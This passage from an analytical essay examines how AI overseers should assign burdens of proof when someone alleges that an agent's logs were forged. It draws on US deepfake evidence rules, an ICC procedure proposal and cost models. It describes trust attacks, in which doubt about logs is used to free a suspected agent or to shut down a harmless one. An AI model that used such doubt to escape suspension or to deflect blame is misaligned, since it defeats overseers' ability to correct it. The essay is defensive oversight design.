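Even after asking every sensible question, the investigator may not know whether someone forged the 2:14 entry. In that case, what happens to the agent depends on rules that someone should have chosen beforehand. The argument that trust attacks defeat oversight relies on two assumptions about those rules. The first is that enough doubt makes an oversight scheme fall back on its default, which is what the scheme does when the evaluator can't decide whether to trust the record. The second is that the default favours the adversary.

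Courts decide in advance who must prove what when a record is challenged. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle a question, and how strong the evidence must be. A threshold showing is what someone objecting to a piece of evidence must produce before anyone has to respond.

### One doubt, two outcomes

Two companies could have the same log but different rules for an agent suspected of deleting a database. The first returns the agent to work unless its guilt is more likely than not. The second keeps the agent suspended until the investigator is at least 95 percent sure that it is innocent. At each company, lawyers persuade the investigator that the chance of forgery is 50 percent instead of 1 percent, which lowers the probability of guilt from 84 percent to 18 percent. The first company then returns its agent to work, but the second keeps its agent suspended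 because the investigator is only 82 percent sure that it is innocent.

The second company's rule has a different weakness, which is that a competitor can get an agent suspended by casting doubt on the log. Suppose the log shows no deletion command from the agent, but a competitor suggests that someone removed one. Suppose too that a tampered log would look clean whatever the agent had done. If the investigator puts the chance of tampering at 1 percent, she is about 99 percent sure that the agent is innocent. If the competitor convinces her that the chance is 50 percent, she is only 94 percent sure and has to suspend the agent, whereas the first company would have let it continue.

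So under either rule, the default favours some adversaries. The first company's rule helps an agent or operator that wants to avoid a suspension, and the second company's rule helps an outsider who wants to stop the agent.

### What American courts ask of a challenger

In an American federal court, the party that offers an item as evidence needs only enough proof for a reasonable jury to find it authentic. The jury can then decide how much to rely on it. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes to the federal rules, describes a case that shows how little proof this can take. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, the defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake, but a court in Virginia accepted the recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. A good voice clone might fool such a witness.

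*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the committee's draft Rule 901(c) for these disputes. A party that says generative AI fabricated an item must first present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication", which means enough for a reasonable person to conclude that the item is fake. The opponent must then convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. A bare claim of fabrication would have no effect under this rule, but a well-founded one would make a recording harder to authenticate than it is now, because a witness who recognised the voice would usually no longer be enough.

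State courts have disagreed about bare claims that a video is fake. In *Matter of M.S.*, decided in February 2026, New York's highest court voted 4–3 to reject videos that seemed to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The majority noted that someone who had held the videos had technical skills. It gave no weight to the match between the room in the videos and the real one, because people who fabricate videos often start from real details. The dissenters objected that a party could now offer no evidence of a deepfake and still make its opponent disprove one. In *State v. Amyda*, a defendant said that a video of him committing sexual abuse might be a deepfake but pointed to no evidence, and an Iowa appeals court found no error in admitting the video.

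The New York majority's reasoning would help the company's lawyers, since six engineers had write access and any of them could have typed a line in a log. That should not be enough under the draft federal rule, because it shows only that forgery was possible. But the draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so it wouldn't apply to a log that an engineer had edited by hand. The committee discussed extending it to every kind of forgery, but Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts its proposals, warned that this would alter settled law on other evidence, such as social media posts. Overseers who write their own rules have no settled law to protect, so they could cover hand-edited logs too.

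It is unclear how much evidence a challenger would need. Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee, suggested that a defendant might pass the test by swearing that he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would still have to find the statement sufficient. Unlike a person, an AI agent doesn't risk prosecution for swearing falsely. If overseers accepted the agent's statement that it never sent the command, they would in effect have no threshold.

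Elizabeth Shapiro, the Justice Department's representative on the committee, predicted that the rule might encourage deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. She also asked how anyone could produce evidence that an undetectable fake was fake. Capra answered that a challenger could rely on other signs, such as the device the item came from. An honest person who disputes a log can also look for other signs. Even if the false line looks perfect, a login record might show that an engineer connected to the server at 2:13.

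A threshold for challenges doesn't prevent every expensive dispute. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a man suing a casino said someone had inserted fake speech into casino and police footage, and pointed to a jolt in the picture lasting 2.44 seconds. The police submitted a declaration from their systems administrator, the casino's owner submitted a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. The objection was specific, so a rule requiring only a specific reason would not have spared them this work.

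A threshold for the judge also doesn't keep unsupported doubts from everyone else. The Iowa defendant argued throughout his trial that the video might be fake. But courts can limit such arguments. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a court overturned a judgment for the defendant because the defence lawyer had argued, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". An oversight team could similarly have one person screen objections, so that general remarks about forgery never reach the person or model that judges the log.

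### Few judges have met a deepfake claim

In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. According to the committee's published results, 931 judges, or 45 percent, replied. Fifteen said that someone in their cases had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake, 914 said that nobody had, and two skipped the question.

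Of the judges who had not encountered such a challenge, 905 said how they would handle one, and 745 of them (82 percent) would require an initial showing. Among the 679 who described the showing they wanted, 42 percent asked for minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35 percent would accept an argued reason for suspicion, and only 3 percent wanted expert evidence.

Judges had been less strict in actual cases. Eight had required an initial showing and nine had not. These total 17 because the two judges who skipped the first question answered this one. Judges who had faced a challenge also seemed less keen on a new rule, though the numbers are tiny. Five of those 15 wanted to amend the rules, compared with 55 percent of the others.

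The survey didn't cover logs, and it can't show how often false claims of forgery affect cases that never reach a ruling. It did find one serious case of fabrication, in which an informant gave the government false recordings that led to the indictment of an innocent person. The fabrication became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice.

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee was divided over whether courts needed Rule 901(c). It didn't release the draft for public comment, choosing to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers first. If it had released the draft that summer, the rule could have taken effect in December 2028 at the earliest, and Furman acknowledged that waiting would delay it by another year. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group that speaks for companies and defence lawyers,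 describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules.

The committee also held back a draft Rule 707, on AI-generated evidence offered without an expert witness. The rule concerns reliability, so it would be relevant to a dispute over whether a model's "concealment" feature is related to concealment. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence. Under its notes, judges would consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

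### A lower threshold for people without access

Dashti proposes a gentler procedure for the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for crimes such as genocide and war crimes. It has three stages:

1. The party offering a digital item explains where it came from, how it was collected and who has kept it. A recording of an order to commit crimes needs a fuller account than a background photograph.
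2. The objector gives a concrete reason for doubt, such as a missing original, inconsistent metadata or a break in the chain of custody. "Videos can be deepfaked" is not enough.
3. The judges choose a response in proportion to the doubt. They can order the disclosure of files, hear an expert, look for corroboration, give the item less weight or, exceptionally, exclude it.

At the second stage, the objector must give a reason but doesn't need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. Objecting takes much less work than authenticating, so a court that investigated every objection would have little time for anything else. But a high threshold would prevent defendants who can't afford experts from objecting. Dashti would therefore lower the threshold further when the other side holds the original file or its metadata, and would have judges consider ordering disclosure before they reject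 an objection as too vague. An objector who fails at this stage can still argue later that the item deserves little weight.

The threshold also has to be low because of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the Court. Article 66 requires the prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and Article 67 protects the accused from any reversal of that burden and from "any onus of rebuttal". Dashti argues that requiring the accused to give a reason for an objection is compatible with both articles, because the reason decides only whether the judges look more closely at one item. The Court already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi, and that doesn't make them prove their innocence. But requiring the accused to produce expert evidence before the judges consider an objection would come close to what Article 67 forbids. The argument is untested, because no chamber of the Court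 has yet decided a fully developed objection of this kind.

### Whether an AI agent has the protections of an accused

These protections exist mainly because a court can imprison an innocent person. The Court tries only human beings, so an AI agent is not an accused, and a suspension is not a conviction. Overseers can also reverse a suspension the next day. They can therefore keep an agent suspended until its operator shows that it is safe, without taking away any right that Articles 66 and 67 protect.

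Whether the operator has to prove its case depends on what is at stake. A company that asks to put its agent back to work has to show that the agent is fit to return, just as an airline has to show that an aircraft is fit to fly. If prosecutors charged the company with a crime over the lost data, they would have to prove the charge and couldn't rely on the oversight team's default.

The engineers need more protection than the agent. If the agent says that one of them typed the 2:14 entry, the investigator can suspend the agent on fairly weak evidence, but the company shouldn't dismiss an engineer on evidence that weak. The investigator should also make the two decisions separately, because suspending the agent doesn't clear the engineer, and returning it to work doesn't mean that the engineer is guilty.

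One reason for the Court's limits is that nobody should lose a dispute because the other side holds the evidence, and that reason does apply to AI oversight. The agent can't access the server's login records. A small firm may use an agent whose logs only its supplier can retrieve, and customers usually can't retrieve any logs.

### Rules for overseers

In court, the party that offers an item as evidence must show that it is authentic. This rule would work badly when an investigator relies on a company's own log to suspend the company's agent. The company knows who had access to the server and holds the login records, so it could challenge the log and wait for her to fail to authenticate it. Overseers should instead put the burden of proof on the log's custodian, at least when the custodian also operates the suspected agent. If the operator couldn't show where its own log came from, its agent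 would stay suspended.

A written procedure might look like this:

1. Before anything goes wrong, the custodian states who can change each log and what would reveal a change.
2. A challenger gives a specific reason that someone can check. A challenger without access to the relevant files needs only a plausible reason to have an overseer inspect them.
3. If the reason survives a quick check, the overseers pause the agent or restrict its permissions. The custodian then has to show that the record is more likely than not authentic.
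4. If entries are missing and the custodian can't explain why, the overseers assume that the entries would have counted against it.
5. The review has a deadline. If the question is still open by then, a default that everyone knew in advance applies.

When the company's lawyers point out that six engineers had write access, the investigator asks for the login records. If the records show an engineer on the server at 2:13, the objection has substance, and she compares the log with the model provider's copies. If the records are missing without explanation, she assumes they would not have helped the company. In either case, doubt about the log is not enough to put the agent back to work.

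The fourth rule also takes away an operator's reason to keep poor logs. American civil courts have a narrower version of this rule, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which lets a judge presume that lost electronic information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, but only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of it. Intent matters less for a temporary suspension than for losing a lawsuit, because an agent whose actions nobody can reconstruct may be dangerous even if its logs were lost by accident.

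This rule would be easy to abuse if applied without judgment. An intruder could delete a few lines to make the operator look guilty, and an engineer could do the same to protect himself. The operator should be able to answer with evidence from the time of the gap, such as an outage report or an alert about a break-in. If the custodian is an outsider with no stake in the dispute, a gap makes its record less useful but gives no reason to suspect the operator.

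### Shutting down a harmless agent

A rule that pauses an agent whenever someone challenges its records gives attackers an easy way to stop a harmless agent. Security engineers call an attack that makes a service unavailable "denial of service". Such an attack usually requires a flood of traffic or a break-in, but here a competitor could do it by sending the company running the agent a new reason to distrust its logs every week.

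Some invented figures show how serious this could be. Stopping the customer-service agent costs $20,000 a day, because people have to do its work, and each review takes three days. The company receives 40 challenges a year. In two of those cases, the agent is faulty and would do $1 million of damage per case if it kept working during the review. Letting the agent keep working during every review therefore costs $2 million a year, and stopping it every time costs $2.4 million.

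The company could instead let the agent keep answering questions but block it from changing data. Suppose this costs $5,000 a day and prevents 95 percent of the damage. The company could also spend $1,000 to screen each challenge and act only on those that give a specific, checkable reason. Suppose 90 percent of sound challenges and 10 percent of baseless ones pass the screen. The last column adds 60 baseless challenges from a competitor.

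| Response to a challenge | Yearly cost, 40 challenges | Yearly cost, 100 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent carry on | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Stop it every time | $2,400,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Block changes every time | $700,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Screen, then stop it | $576,000 | $996,000 |
| Screen, then block changes | $414,000 | $564,000 |

The competitor's campaign costs the company $3.6 million if it stops the agent at every challenge, but only $150,000 if it screens challenges and then blocks changes. A skilled attacker would get more baseless challenges past the screen. If half passed, screening and then blocking changes would cost about $1.15 million with 100 challenges, still less than any other response.

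These results depend heavily on how much damage a faulty agent could do. With 40 challenges, stopping the agent every time becomes the cheapest response once the damage exceeds about $18 million per case, because screening misses one sound challenge in ten and an agent that can't change data can still do some harm. With 100 challenges, the threshold is about $45 million. For a system that could cause a catastrophe, overseers may have to accept that attackers will sometimes stop it with baseless challenges.

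Preparation can make even that default affordable. If outside witnesses hold fingerprints of the log and the provider has its own copies, the company might need only an hour to answer a claim that someone edited the log. An hour's stoppage costs about $830, so 100 such claims would cost about $83,000. Answering claims this quickly also weakens the premise that overseers need more effort to restore confidence than an adversary needs to lower it. A claim that the harness wrote false entries from the start would still take longer to investigate.

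Stopping isn't a safe default for every system. If an agent guards a company's network, the company needs a substitute ready, such as an earlier version of the agent, a different supplier's agent or staff on call. If someone casts doubt on the records of an AI monitor that watches other agents, overseers should bring in another monitor or pause those agents, because switching off only the monitor would leave them unsupervised.

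### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging duties, including the six-month minimum for keeping logs, will cover only high-risk systems and won't apply before December 2027.

An ordinary customer-service agent probably isn't a high-risk system, so the company with the missing database might have no duty under the Act to keep the 2:14 entry. Even for high-risk systems, the logging articles don't specify who must prove that a disputed log is authentic. The minimum retention period is six months, so if a customer complains in the seventh, the company may have lawfully deleted the log, and overseers couldn't fairly hold its absence against the company. They would need to order the company to preserve its logs as soon as a dispute began.
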